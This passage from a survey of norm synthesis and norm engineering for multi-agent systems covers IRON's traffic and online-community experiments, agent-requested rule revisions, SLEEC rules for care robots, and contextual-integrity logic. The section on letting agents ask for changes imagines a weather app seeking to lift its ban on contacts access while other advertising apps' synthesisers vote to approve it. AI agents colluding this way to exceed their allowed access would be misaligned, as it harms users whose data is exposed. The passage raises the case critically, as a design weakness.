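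The method assumes that one of the agents involved caused the conflict, that the action was visible, and that the harm came one step later. These assumptions hold for a collision but not for the weather app. Suppose the assistant hands over the contacts on Monday, the app sends its advertisement on Wednesday, and a relative complains on Thursday. A program that examines only the moment before the complaint will never find the handover. IRON also can't write a norm against a conflict until that conflict has happened once. This does no harm in a simulator, but a user can't get back an address book that has already gone to an advertiser.

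A new norm is only a guess, so IRON scores it on two measures. Effectiveness is based on what happens when agents obey the norm, and necessity on what happens when they violate it. At each time step, IRON computes

- for effectiveness, the share of the agents obeying the norm that did not end up in a conflict;
- for necessity, the share of the agents violating the norm that did end up in one.

IRON then updates each score from its old value *μ* to (1 − *γ*)*μ* + *γr*, where *r* is the new share and *γ* is the learning rate. Both scores start at 0.5. If *γ* is 0.1 and three of four obedient cars avoid a crash, *r* is 0.75 and effectiveness rises from 0.5 to 0.525. To avoid reacting to chance fluctuations, IRON takes the last 100 values of each score and computes a band of one standard deviation around their average.

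In the traffic experiment, IRON drops a norm if the top of either its effectiveness band or its necessity band falls below 0.2. It considers a norm for generalisation if the bottom of the effectiveness band is above 0.6 and the bottom of the necessity band is above 0.4. The other norms that the general one would replace must pass the same test. IRON can later split a general norm because it keeps scoring the specific norms it has merged.

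### The traffic junction

The full experiment uses a grid of 21 by 21 cells with two crossing roads. Cars enter at random points, head for random exits and move one cell per tick, the simulator's unit of time. Each car sees the three cells ahead of it (left, front and right) and either goes or stops. It goes unless a norm forbids it, and it violates norms at a rate set by the experimenter. Morales ran 100 simulations of up to 50,000 ticks at each violation rate. A run counted as settled once the norms had stayed the same for 5,000 ticks and no collision had occurred that the norms failed to cover.

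In a typical run, with 30% violations, the first collision came at tick 13 and the norms last changed at tick 2,213. By then, IRON had tried 35 of the 343 norms its language can express and reduced them to six.

| A car must stop if there is | Effectiveness | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| a car on its left heading right | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| a car on its left and one in front, both heading left | 0.95 | 0.64 |
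| a car in front heading the same way | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| a car in front and one on its right, both heading left | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| nothing in front, and a car on its right heading left | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| nothing on its left, and a car on its right heading left | 0.92 | 0.26 |

Cars that comply with these norms do not cause collisions, although a car that violates a norm can still hit them. The six norms contain ten conditions in total. BASE, a simpler program that never generalises, needed 16 norms with 48 conditions for the same junction.

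IRON also works when agents often violate norms. All 100 runs settled at violation rates up to 30%, and between 78% and 96% of them settled at rates from 40% to 60%. At 80%, IRON no longer settled, because it kept dropping norms and bringing them back. BASE settled in 72% of runs at a violation rate of 30% and in none at higher rates. The language allows more than 10¹⁰³ different sets of norms, so finding a workable one after trying a few dozen is impressive and would not be expected from the worst-case complexity results.

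The scores are less convincing as a measure of whether a norm is good. The third norm in the table amounts to "keep your distance". Its necessity is only 0.33 because the car in front rarely stops, so most drivers who follow too closely don't crash. Necessity measures how often a violation does harm, but not how bad the harm is. If breaking a norm caused a crash one time in ten, its necessity would settle near 0.1 and IRON would drop it, which few road authorities would agree with.

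The norms in the table can also make two cars block each other, which the scores do not show. When the two cars from the small example meet, *b* has a car on its left heading right, so the first norm requires it to stop. Car *a* has a car on its right heading left and nothing in front, so the fifth norm requires it to stop as well. If both comply, neither gets through, yet each stop counts as a success because no collision follows. In the simulation, one of the cars would sooner or later violate its norm and move, so the experimenter might never notice the problem. A designer who wants traffic to flow would have to count long delays as conflicts too.

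Later programs address some of these weaknesses. According to Morales, SIMON generalises on less evidence and so produces even shorter sets of norms. LION searches for norms that other norms make superfluous, which might remove one side of the standoff. In the evolutionary program described earlier, Morales and Wooldridge (2017) also require that complying with the norms be a rational choice for the agents.

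At low violation rates, 100 runs ended with about 20 different sets of norms, all of which met the same standard. As with the two trains in the tunnel, the method gives no reason for choosing among them.

### What the designer still supplies

Morales claims that this approach works in many domains with "little domain-dependent information". Readers can check this claim against the two experiments, because he lists what he had to write for each.

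| The designer supplies | Road junction | Online community |
|---|---|---|
| a language for describing the system | cells, walls, cars and their headings | posts, their authors, sections and types of content |
| a test for conflicts | two cars in the same cell | a user complains about a post |
| a description of an agent's situation | the three cells ahead | who is posting, what type of content, in which section |
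| a way to recognise actions | going or stopping | uploading a post |
| a way to assign blame | comparison with earlier collisions | the author of the post |
| a hierarchy for generalising | "anything" covers every heading, a wall and an empty cell | "any user", "any section", and "inappropriate" for spam, pornography, violence and insults |
| thresholds | drop a norm below 0.2 | five values from 0.1 to 0.9 |

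The list is short and omits substantial work. The designer does not have to write out candidate norms, predict how the agents will behave or work through every state the system can reach. The claim is fair in comparison with the off-line methods of the previous section.

But most of a norm's content comes from these few items. IRON can only write norms in the language it is given, and the traffic language has no term for ambulances, so no simulation could produce a norm to give way to them. The hierarchy for the online community already classes spam, pornography, violence and insults as "inappropriate" before any user has complained. Every post in the simulator also comes with its correct type, whereas on a real website somebody would have to decide which posts are spam.

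The test for conflicts matters most. The judgement that collisions are bad is part of the program's input, which is easy to overlook because everybody agrees with it. IRON discovers which actions lead to collisions. This is useful when people agree on what to avoid but don't know how to avoid it. It does not help with the weather app, where the open question is whether this user minds.

### The online community

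The second experiment comes closer to that question, because users' complaints take the place of collisions. Morales simulated 100 active members to represent a community of 10,000 in which most people rarely post. At each tick, every member views one post and has a 5% chance of uploading a post to one of three sections. "Moderate" members upload only acceptable posts and complain about every inappropriate post they see. Spammers upload only spam and never complain about it. Each run lasts 5,000 ticks, with complaints beginning at tick 500.

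With 70 moderates and 30 spammers, IRON settled on 30 norms by tick 534, each forbidding one particular spammer to upload spam in any section. It had merged each spammer's three norms, one per section, into one, but it never reached the general rule that nobody may upload spam. To generalise over users, IRON would first need such a norm for every member, and it creates none for the moderates because they never upload spam. A new spammer can therefore post spam until somebody complains.

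IRON could not measure effectiveness in this setting, because a member who obeys the norm doesn't upload the prohibited post, and IRON can't observe posts that were never made. It could therefore evaluate norms only by their necessity, which here is the share of spam views that lead to a complaint. Since moderates always complain and spammers never do, necessity is close to the share of moderates in the population.

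The outcome then depends on how that share compares with the threshold for dropping a norm. With 70% moderates, IRON settled when the threshold was 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5. With 50%, it settled at 0.1 and 0.3, and with 30% only at 0.1. In all other cases, it repeatedly dropped the norm as unnecessary and brought it back after the next complaint with a new score of 0.5, which then fell again.

The threshold sets how many people must object before their objection becomes a rule. At 0.1, a minority of 30% can impose a ban on everyone else, while at 0.5 a ban needs a majority. Morales tried several values, but no simulation can determine which of them is fair. The experimenter also specified that 70% of the members dislike spam, and IRON recovered a figure near 70%. This shows that the program can turn complaints into norms, but not whether real people complain often enough, or honestly enough, for the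 method to work. The hurried user in the weather example did not complain, and an organised group could get harmless posts banned by complaining about them.

Mendizabal Borda (2015), in *Automated synthesis of norms in social networks*, argues that IRON and SIMON are unsuitable for online communities because they were designed for traffic. It makes sense to act immediately after a collision, but one complaint may reflect only one person's taste. A successor called DESMON therefore creates a norm only after collecting enough complaints. This weakens the claim of generality, since moving from traffic to online communities required a new program as well as a new description language.

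Mendizabal Borda also worked with Fanscup, a company that runs websites for football fans. Its managers had appointed their most active users as moderators, but found that some stopped moderating and others enforced their own opinions instead of the site's rules. Most users never read the rules, which had not changed since the site began. These problems are good reasons to want norms that follow users' opinions. But the evaluation of DESMON used simulated users, so it remains unknown whether Fanscup's members would have accepted DESMON's norms.

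### Revising norms when a goal is missed

IRON reacts to single incidents, but a designer may want to change the norms when the system as a whole misses a goal. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* sketches a framework for this. One component monitors which norms the agents obey and in what circumstances. Another compares this record with the system's goals and decides whether to relax a norm so that it forbids less, strengthen it so that it forbids more, or replace it.

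One example is a 10 km road with a speed limit of 15 km/h and a fine of €10,000. The goal is that no car should spend more than 35 minutes on the road, but a car that obeys the limit needs 40 minutes. The designer could raise the limit to 20 km/h, which cuts the trip to 30 minutes, or remove the limit after the first half of the road. Cutting the fine to €5 would also help because more drivers would break the limit, though it is strange to keep a rule that the designer hopes drivers will ignore.

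In another example, the goal is to limit noise in a neighbourhood, but drivers too often exceed a limit of 50 km/h. One suggested revision is to admit only scooters, assuming that they cannot go faster than that. This may not make the neighbourhood quieter, because scooters can be noisy even at low speeds. The revision follows logically from the link between speed and noise that the designer supplied, so its effectiveness depends on how accurate that link is.

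The paper presents this as groundwork and reports no experiments. It assumes that monitoring is perfect and that the goal each norm serves is already recorded. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz later developed the idea further. *Agent-directed Runtime Norm Synthesis* (Morris-Martin, De Vos and colleagues, 2023) summarises their work. A 2018 version uses a Bayesian network, a model of how probabilities depend on each other, to learn how obeying or violating norms relates to meeting the system's goals. It then picks a set of three norms from a collection, or assembles a new set if no existing set works. A 2019 version changes the sanctions to keep the system meeting its goals. In both versions, success means meeting the system's goals, which may differ from what any individual agent or user wants.

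### Letting agents ask for changes

Morris-Martin and colleagues object to that priority. They see no reason to exclude agents from decisions about the norms they must follow. They let an agent request a revision when the norms prevent it from achieving its goal, and the request then goes through several stages.

1. The agent reports what it tried, what happened and what it expected to happen.
2. A "synthesiser", an agent responsible for a group of others, collects a record of up to seven states around the event.
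3. A learning program called XHAIL searches for a change to the rules that would make the record come out as the agent wanted. It uses inductive logic programming, which looks for logical rules that fit given examples.
4. The other synthesisers vote on whether their own agents could still act successfully under the new rules.
5. A final agent, called the Oracle, checks the proposal against a list of revisions it must not accept.

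The test case is a building with two rooms, eight agents that want to visit both, and two synthesisers. The researchers ran the simulation eight times for each of four faults they planted in the rules. In the first experiment, a pointless rule penalised whoever entered a room first, and the system removed it in six of the eight runs. In the second, a rule that records who is in a room was missing, and the system restored it in five. The researchers had to stop the other three runs by hand because some of the searches never finished.

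In the third experiment, rooms had a maximum capacity, and the rules needed an exception to allow more people in during a meeting. All eight runs produced this exception. The fourth experiment combined a pointless rule with a faulty condition in another rule, and all eight runs succeeded. The failures in the first two experiments came from missing information, since each synthesiser has information only about its own agents. Giving every synthesiser the complete record would avoid this, but it made the search considerably slower.

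These results show that a program can repair a small set of rules while the system is running. It can do so by adding an exception, for example, which IRON's prohibitions can express only by narrowing their conditions. The test setup was favourable, though, because the researchers knew the right answer in each case, the agents always complied, and a person had marked which rules the program was allowed to change. The agents also attributed any unwanted result to the rules.

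The third experiment shows how much depends on the Oracle. Some proposed revisions would have deleted the capacity limit altogether, which would have satisfied the agents who wanted to get in. Only the Oracle's list prevented this. Somebody had to know that a limit on the number of people in a room serves a purpose even when it frustrates everyone it keeps out. Morris-Martin and colleagues suggest that a learning agent or another institution could write this list in future, but in the experiments it was given.

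The same issue would be more serious for a voice assistant, where the agents are the apps. A weather app that is banned from accessing the user's contacts could file a request to lift the ban, and synthesisers that represent other advertising apps would have good reason to agree. The user is not one of the agents, so the Oracle's list would have to include the user's interests from the start.

### Choosing norms by the values they promote

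Another line of research chooses norms for the moral values they support. One example is *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making* (Serramia et al., 2018), which Morris-Martin and colleagues cite among the methods that select a suitable subset from a fixed set of norms. Unlike IRON, which searches for norms that avoid a known harm, these methods start with existing norms and select which ones to put into force.

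For the weather app, the candidates might be a norm that forbids sharing contacts, which protects privacy, and a norm that permits sharing them for storm warnings, which protects the safety of relatives. Given that its user ranks safety above privacy, the assistant can choose the second. With many candidates, a program could do this far faster than a person. But somebody has to write the candidates and judge which values each one promotes, and, as in Bench-Capon's model, the ranking of those values must be known in advance. Asking users for their ranking may not help much, because a person who says that privacy comes first may still want the storm warnings to go out.

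## Case studies of norms written with domain experts

In the simulations above, the programs took their idea of a bad outcome from whoever set up the experiment. An engineer who builds a robot for a care home may not know what counts as a bad outcome there, so some researchers ask carers, lawyers, ethicists and users to help write the norms. The work usually has four steps:

1. Collect the principles, laws and customary practices that apply.
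2. Fix a vocabulary of roles, of events that the program can notice, and of measurements that it can take.
3. Write rules in that vocabulary.
4. Look for rules that conflict and for situations that no rule covers.

For the weather app, the vocabulary would need an event that represents a request for contacts and a measurement that records the request's purpose. If the assistant can't find out the purpose, it can't apply a norm about advertising, however well the experts worded it.

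### Norms that nobody writes down

Norms are hard to extract from existing texts such as laws, manuals and reports, even though using these texts may seem easier than consulting experts. Kayser and Nouioua explain in *Representing Knowledge about Norms* that writers expect their readers to know the norms of a field and therefore seldom state them.

Kayser and Nouioua want a program to read the car-crash reports of up to five lines that drivers send to insurers, and to identify the same cause of the accident as a human reader would. When a driver writes "The car before me braked suddenly", a reader concludes that both cars were heading the same way with nothing between them, and that the writer had to brake to avoid a crash. None of this follows from the sentence by logic alone. In another report, a driver who is turning right meets an oncoming car that is partly in the wrong lane because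 it is overtaking a parked vehicle. To analyse this report, the researchers had to supply rules themselves, for example that a moving car must keep to its normal lane unless it is overtaking.

Kayser and Nouioua exclude legal norms from their study, and statutes at least state their main rules. The difficulty is greatest for everyday practice, which supplies most of the norms a home robot needs. Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, point out that a human carer naturally closes the curtains before dressing a person, asks permission and checks that the room is warm enough. They regard such considerations as implied in the job of caring. Carers may therefore not think to mention them when an engineer asks for a list of rules.

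### From an abstract norm to a concrete one

A written norm may still be too vague for a program to apply. *How to Concretize Norms in NMAS?* (normative multi-agent systems), by Felicíssimo, Briot and colleagues, gives an example from Australian television. An abstract norm requires television programmes to show a rating so that viewers can tell whether a programme is suitable for children. Scheduling software cannot act on the word "suitable". In the example, the public broadcasters ABC and SBS translate it into three age limits, 12, 14 and 18, while the commercial broadcaster Nine uses only 15 and 18.

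Felicíssimo and colleagues store this information in a norm ontology, which is a formal model of the concepts in a field and the relations between them, with norms attached to the concepts. A station belongs to a corporation and has a location. The location lies in a country, the country has a government, and the government has a media agency, which holds the rating norm. The developer writes rules that pass norms along these links:

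- from the agency to its government;
- from the government to the country;
- from the country to the places within it;
- from a place to the stations there.

Another rule passes each corporation's age limits to its stations. A reasoning program then works out which norms apply to each agent. An agent at ABV, ABC's station in Melbourne, must show a rating of 12, 14 or 18. Under the same abstract norm, an agent at GTV, Nine's station in the same city, must show a rating of 15 or 18.

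This saves developers from writing the norm into every station's software. But the reasoning program only distributes the translation. A person still has to enter the age limits, and a broadcaster has to decide which limit applies to each programme. Felicíssimo and colleagues present the case as an illustrative scenario, so it shows that the technique works but not that a broadcaster would be satisfied with the result.

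A second norm in the scenario shows how a translation can go wrong. It requires foreign programmes to have subtitles in the national language, which for Nine becomes a duty to show foreign programmes with English subtitles. Taken literally, this duty would require Nine to subtitle a British comedy in English. Every viewer knows that subtitles are for people who don't understand the programme's language, which is probably why the norm doesn't state this.

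Electronic institutions also keep general norms apart from local facts. An electronic institution is a set of roles and norms that software agents accept when they join, much as bidders accept the rules of an auction house. Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2018), in *Norms, Institutions, and Robots*, mention an early design tool, ISLANDER, whose institutions make violations impossible. They develop their own version for groups of robots and people, and define an institution as a tuple

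⟨Arts, Roles, Acts, Norms⟩

where Arts are artefacts and Acts are actions. A norm combines a qualifier such as "must" with a role, an action and an object. In football, must(goalkeeper, defend, ownGoal) obliges the goalkeeper to defend their own goal.

To apply an institution in a particular setting, a designer adds a "grounding", which assigns a role to each agent, links the institution's actions to things the agents can physically do, and links its artefacts to real objects. Suppose some children playing football in a meadow choose two trees as a goal, make Tom the goalkeeper, and count blocking the ball as defending. The abstract norm that a goalkeeper must defend the goal then obliges Tom to block shots between the trees. With a different grounding, the same institution regulates a match between robots.

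This partly answers Serramia and colleagues' objection that a list of contexts made for one technology is of little use for the next. The abstract part carries over and designers only have to redo the grounding, but the grounding needs most of the domain knowledge. Children can quickly agree on two trees, but a care home may find it harder to decide whether a daughter who visits every day is a carer or a visitor. She cannot be both under Tomic and colleagues' definition, which gives each agent exactly one role.

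### Deriving rules for a robot that dresses people

The main recent body of work with experts concerns SLEEC rules, which cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. According to *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), these rules determine how a system responds to particular circumstances without changing its overall objectives.

Townsend and colleagues describe a process for deriving such rules, using the example of a robot that helps people dress at home. The robot has cameras, voice recognition, a touch screen and a connection to a support team, and it can open and close the curtains. The user wears a smart watch that detects falls.

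The process starts with a list of principles. Townsend and colleagues take seven from the philosopher W. D. Ross, including justice, benevolence and the avoidance of harm, and add others from laws, professional codes, religious customs and AI guidelines. They do not rank the principles, because they think their relative importance depends on the situation.

Next, the participants connect the principles to what the robot can do. A robot can't measure autonomy, so the participants need a proxy, such as whether the user has assented, which the robot can detect through voice recognition. This step can also reveal problems with the equipment, such as a camera-based motion sensor that raises more privacy concerns than an infrared one. The result is a set of simple preliminary rules, such as opening the curtains when the user asks.

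In the remaining stages, the participants look for concerns that a rule raises, decide which principle matters more when two conflict, and add an exception, which they call a defeater. They then examine the rule again, because the exception may cause new problems. The rule about the curtains develops as follows.

| Version of the rule | Principles it serves | Principles it harms |
|---|---|---|
| Open the curtains when the user asks | autonomy | privacy, if the user is undressed |
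| …unless the user is undressed; then refuse and explain why | privacy, explainability | autonomy, psychological health |
| …unless the user is highly distressed; then open them after all | autonomy, psychological health | privacy |

A robot could follow each version if it could recognise when a user is "highly distressed", but that phrase is nearly as vague as "suitable for children". *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) proposes expressing SLEEC rules in fuzzy logic, where a statement can be true to a degree. This suits distress better than a plain yes or no, but somebody must still decide how much distress justifies overriding the user's privacy.

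Townsend and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can be sure of having found every exception to a rule. They mention that the curtains could safely open at night with the lights off, but do not add this exception to their finished rule. They suggest stopping when further refinement no longer makes anyone more confident in the rule.

Their examples support this caution. Under another rule, the robot must close the curtains when dressing the user, unless the room is on the third floor or above. On the fifth floor, the robot may dress someone with the curtains open. But if the curtains are closed and the undressed user asks for daylight, the robot refuses. The rules reflect different assumptions about whether anyone can see in, although they do not contradict each other, since the robot can always comply with both.

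Townsend and colleagues call the work a "proof of concept" that leaves aside many questions of feasibility. It makes a good case that people can turn a word like "privacy" into an instruction about curtains, but it cannot show how much time a group of carers and lawyers would need to do the same for everything a robot does in a day.

### A language that lawyers and programs can both read

Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, describe a formal language for SLEEC rules. The general pattern is:

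> when *event* and *condition*, then *response* within *time limit*, unless *exception*, then *other response*

The condition, the time limit and everything from "unless" onwards are optional. One rule for a home-care robot is "when MealTime then InformUser within 10 minutes unless userOccupied then RemindLater". Names that start with a capital letter are events, and those that start with a lowercase letter are measurements the robot can look up. A rule can have several exceptions. If more than one holds, the outermost takes priority, so the robot opens the curtains for a user who is both distressed and undressed.

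When a rule has an exception with no response of its own, the rule does not apply at all while the exception holds, which is easy to overlook. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, give the example "when DressingRequest then DressingStarted within 10 minutes unless curtainsOpen". The exception protects the user's privacy, but while the curtains are open, this rule doesn't oblige the robot to dress the user. Feng and colleagues mention a claustrophobic patient who insists on open curtains. Unless another rule helps, that patient could stay undressed all day.

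The ten-minute limit also translates the abstract term "promptly" into a number. Feng and colleagues want the robot to complete the task promptly, but the rule limits only how long the robot may take to start, so a robot that starts after nine minutes and then takes two hours to finish still complies.

Once rules have an exact meaning, a robot can also reason with them while running. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) shows how to do this using standard logic software, with the caveat that the complete system still needs an ethical review.

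### What automated checks found in expert-written rules

Feng and colleagues built a tool that translates SLEEC rules into first-order logic and looks for four kinds of problem:

- conflicts, where the system cannot comply with all the rules;
- redundancy, where a rule adds nothing to the others;
- insufficiency, where the rules fail to prevent something undesirable;
- restrictiveness, where the rules prevent something the system is supposed to do.

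Teams that included ethicists, lawyers, philosophers, psychologists and engineers used the tool in nine case studies, on systems such as care robots, factory robots and drones that detect diseased trees. Eight people with technical and non-technical backgrounds had written the 233 rules. The teams found 62 problems, or about one for every four rules.

This is the best quantitative evidence on how well experts write norms. It suggests that experts from outside computer science can write norms in a formal language and work with a checker's diagnoses, but that they make mistakes often enough that nobody should install their rules without checking them. The count of mistakes leaves out errors of substance, because the tool detects only problems that do not depend on the field of application. For example, it would not flag a rule that gives the robot ten minutes for something a nurse would do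 in two.

Calinescu and colleagues illustrate the checks with a robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments cook pasta and calls for help in an emergency. They chose these tasks with potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona. One rule requires the robot to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. The checks led to a revision of another rule, which concerns falls.

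| | Original rule | Revised rule |
|---|---|---|
| When | somebody is lying on the floor | somebody is lying on the floor |
| The robot must | call emergency support within 4 minutes | call emergency support within 4 minutes |
| Unless | the person does not assent | the person is responsive and does not assent |
| Then it must | not call for 4 minutes | not call for 1 minute |

Suppose the user falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm goes off half a minute later. Under the original rule, the robot must not call until four minutes after the fall, but the smoke rule requires a call well before then. (In their discussion, Calinescu and colleagues put the original ban at three minutes, which leads to the same conflict.) With a one-minute ban, the robot always has at least a minute left to report a fire that starts after the fall.

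The repair has a drawback that the checker doesn't measure. When someone says "I'm fine, don't call anyone", the rules now forbid a call for only one minute, after which they neither require nor forbid one. The team could instead have kept the longer ban and lifted it whenever the smoke alarm sounds. Both repairs remove the conflict, and only people who know how often patients wrongly insist that they are fine can choose well between them.

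The original rule also had a more dangerous problem. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the rule forbade the robot to call for help for the people who needed it most. Every carer knows that unconscious people can't answer questions, and leaving this out is the kind of omission that Kayser and Nouioua describe. As well as editing the rule, the developers have to give the robot a new way to tell a refusal from silence, for instance by asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reply.

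The tool can detect such a problem only if somebody has specified that the robot must be able to summon help for an unresponsive person. It checks rules against a list of things to avoid, to see if they are too weak, and a list of things the system must be able to do, to see if they are too strict. People write both lists, so a danger that nobody thought of will be missing from both the rules and the list of things to avoid. The rules may therefore be incomplete even if the tool finds no problems.

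Another check compares the robot's design with the rules. In Calinescu and colleagues' example, the engineers have accidentally designed the robot to finish its current task before responding to an emergency. The program finds a sequence of events in which the user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients, and the call goes out after five minutes instead of four.

### How far the care-robot evidence reaches

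Feng and colleagues report that people without technical training find the rule language accessible, and Calinescu and colleagues add that such people helped to define it. These reports are encouraging, but they come from closely connected researchers. Townsend, Calinescu and Cavalcanti co-authored the papers on the elicitation method and the checking tool, as well as the 2026 overview. A trial by a care provider with no connection to the project would be more convincing.

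The overview describes difficulties in working with mixed groups. Non-technical participants often propose rules that nobody can implement, while engineers miss subtleties in the rules. Some disagreements about values may have no solution, and Calinescu and colleagues would rather cancel a robot than release it without an agreed set of rules. They call translating principles into rules for one application a substantial undertaking, and suggest that developers of similar products share collections of rules. This agrees with the claim by Serramia and colleagues that domain knowledge is hard to obtain, but neither group reports how many hours the work takes. A prototype demonstration also can't show how much work it takes to keep the rules correct for years.

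Experts also cannot know in advance what each user wants. Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge that individual preferences may remain unknown until somebody starts using the system. A panel could easily write a norm for the weather app:

> When an app requests the user's contacts, withhold them, unless the app needs them for storm warnings and the user wants relatives warned.

Even with this norm, each assistant still has to find out whether its own user wants relatives warned.

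### Norms that the participants negotiate

When a system serves many organisations, no single panel can represent them all. *The Uses of Norms*, by Singh, Arrott and colleagues, discusses norms for sociotechnical systems, which combine software, people and organisations. Its case is the Ocean Observatories Initiative, a thirty-year, $400 million project to collect and share data about the sea. The system had to support thousands of participants and tens of thousands of physical resources, such as underwater vehicles. Designers can't list in advance everything participants will want over thirty years, so Singh and colleagues propose that participants create and renegotiate norms while the system is running.

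Each organisation in the system defines roles, and anyone who takes on a role accepts its norms. Singh and colleagues use a professor on a PhD committee to illustrate the three parts of a role.

| Part of a role | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifications | what someone needs in order to take the role | a university identity |
| Privileges | what the role allows or empowers them to do | reviewing the student's lab notebook, deciding whether the student passes |
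| Liabilities | what the role obliges them to do | attending the defence |

In one scenario, a teacher near Chesapeake Bay wants to show a class how acidic the local water is. The teacher joins a community where a researcher shares sensor data and, by joining, accepts the community's conditions of use. In another scenario, two research institutions agree to share equipment. Either may leave, but a norm can forbid it from aborting experiments that are still running. That norm depends on domain knowledge, since an experiment stopped halfway may be worthless. In this case, the people negotiating the norm already have that knowledge.

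Singh and colleagues allow both regimentation and enforcement, and the organisation responsible deals with any violations that a monitor or other participants report.

The approach avoids the need to extract knowledge from experts, but it requires participants with the time and motivation to negotiate. Research institutions have both, but someone who only wants a weather forecast is unlikely to negotiate terms with an app. The evidence is also limited, since Singh and colleagues describe the applications in their chapter as early-stage research. They also say that methods for finding conflicts early still need work. Norms from many separate negotiations would probably conflict more often than 233 rules written by eight people.

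Researchers were still discussing these problems at a seminar in the summer of 2025, with 36 participants on site. The seminar report, *Policy Modeling and Reasoning in Sociotechnical Systems* by De Vos, Fornara and colleagues, separates whether agents comply with a machine-readable policy from whether the policy represents what people need, and lists both among the field's important challenges. It also says that engineering has advanced faster than science in this area. ODRL, an established Web standard for stating how others may use digital content, still has no formal semantics, so two programs could interpret the same policy differently.

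### A proposal for software teams

In *Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams*, Dam, Mahala and colleagues (2025) propose applying norms to teams in which a few people work with tens or hundreds of AI agents that write and test code. They have implemented the core components of the individual agents but report no results. The reasoning about norms, the experiments with several agents and the studies with human developers are all future work.

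In Dam and colleagues' design, a norm has a subject, an object, an antecedent and a consequent. For example, once the coding agent has implemented a task, it can expect the testing agent to test the code for privacy leaks. The testing agent is the subject of this norm in the usual sense and the coding agent is the object, but Dam and colleagues label them the other way round. A system that assigned duties to the labelled subject would give the test to the coding agent, so developers would need to agree on a convention before writing many norms.

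Each agent would reject or revise goals that violate a norm, discard plans that violate one, such as a plan to write a secret access key into the code, and monitor its actions for accidental violations. If an agent broke a commitment, the system would create a new one to repair the damage, for instance by passing the task to a human reviewer.

Dam and colleagues propose taking the first norms from domain knowledge, ethical frameworks and the project's own policies. Developers, and possibly machine learning, would help write them. The team would still have to translate these sources into norms, as in the cases of the television stations and the care robot. In one of their examples, a badly configured program records users' IP addresses, and the agent's monitor detects that this violates a privacy norm. It can do so only if somebody has already decided that an IP address in a log counts as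 private data.

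## Surveys that ask users which data flows are acceptable

Since experts cannot predict every user's wishes, researchers who study home devices often ask users directly. Many of their surveys build on contextual integrity, the theory mentioned earlier that whether a flow of information is acceptable depends on its context.

### The five parameters of contextual integrity

Nissenbaum (2010) argues in *Privacy in Context* that people mainly want information to flow appropriately, not simply to flow less. In her view, privacy is neither a right to control personal information nor a right to restrict access to it.

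The theory describes a flow by its sender, its recipient, its subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and a transmission principle (the condition under which the information may pass). *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, by Datta, Blocki and colleagues, gives confidentiality, reciprocity, consent and notice as examples of transmission principles. Most of its cases come from health care, where a patient expects to share symptoms with a doctor but does not expect the doctor to pass them on to people not involved in the treatment. The two flows differ only in their sender and recipient.

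The weather app's request looks like this:

| Parameter | Value |
|---|---|
| Sender | the voice assistant, which holds the address book |
| Recipient | the company behind the weather app |
| Subject | the user, and everyone in the address book |
| Type of information | names and contact details |
| Transmission principle | the user says yes when asked, and the company uses the data for advertising |

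The subject entry is awkward because the people in the address book are subjects too, and nobody has asked them. The transmission principle is awkward because it combines consent with a purpose, and people may feel differently about the two. For example, if the company wanted the contacts for storm warnings, the purpose would change but the consent would not.

### Contextual integrity in logic

In *Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2006), Barth, Datta and colleagues expressed such norms in temporal logic. Their logic can represent many of the privacy rules in the American laws HIPAA (health data), COPPA (children's data) and GLBA (financial data). Several compliance questions then become standard problems that existing algorithms can solve.

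The logic separates positive norms, which allow a flow, from negative norms, which rule one out. As Datta and colleagues explain, a flow complies if it satisfies at least one positive norm and all the negative norms that apply to it:

(φ₁⁺ ∨ … ∨ φₙ⁺) ∧ (φ₁⁻ ∧ … ∧ φₘ⁻)

For example, one positive norm in HIPAA allows a hospital to disclose health information for treatment. A negative norm requires the patient's authorisation to disclose psychotherapy notes, with a few exceptions. A hospital that sends such notes to another hospital for treatment without authorisation satisfies the first norm but violates the second.

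Norms can also impose future duties, so Barth and colleagues define two degrees of compliance. An action complies weakly if it meets every present requirement, and strongly if some continuation of events would satisfy the whole policy. For example, a norm might let the assistant hand over the contacts only if the app later notifies everyone on the list. If one entry has a name but no number or address, handing over the list complies weakly but not strongly, because the app can never notify that person.

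Datta and colleagues present a later logic that refers to times explicitly. In a slightly simplified form of their notation, a norm for the weather app could read:

send(assistant, app, *m*, *τ*) ∧ tagged(*m*, user, contacts) → purp(*m*, storm-warning) ∨ ∃*τ′* (*τ′* < *τ* ∧ consents(user, *τ′*))

Under this formula, the assistant may send the app a message *m* with the user's contacts at time *τ* only if the purpose is storm warnings or the user consented at some earlier time *τ′*. The formula is precise, but a hurried yes given a second before the transfer satisfies it. To exclude that case, a developer would have to define consent more narrowly, for instance as a choice in the settings menu.

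The purpose is harder to check, because a program can read the time of a message from a log but not what the recipient wants the data for. Datta and colleagues therefore leave statements about purposes and beliefs for people to judge. Their program treats each statement as true, false or unknown, checks as much of the policy as it can, and returns the rest to a human auditor. If the user never consented, the auditor would have to find out whether the company really wanted the contacts for storm warnings.

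Legislators had already decided what HIPAA's norms should say, but developers of voice assistants have to find much of the content elsewhere, and one option is to ask users. In *Crowdsourced, Actionable and Verifiable Contextual Informational Norms*, Shvartzshnaider, Tong and colleagues (2016) use a survey to collect users' expectations, translate them into rules with the parameters of contextual integrity, and encode the rules in Datalog, a logic programming language.

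### Ratings for smart-home devices

To turn the theory into a questionnaire, researchers list possible values for each parameter, combine the values into scenarios, discard those that make no sense, and ask people to rate the rest. They treat broad agreement in the ratings as evidence of a norm.

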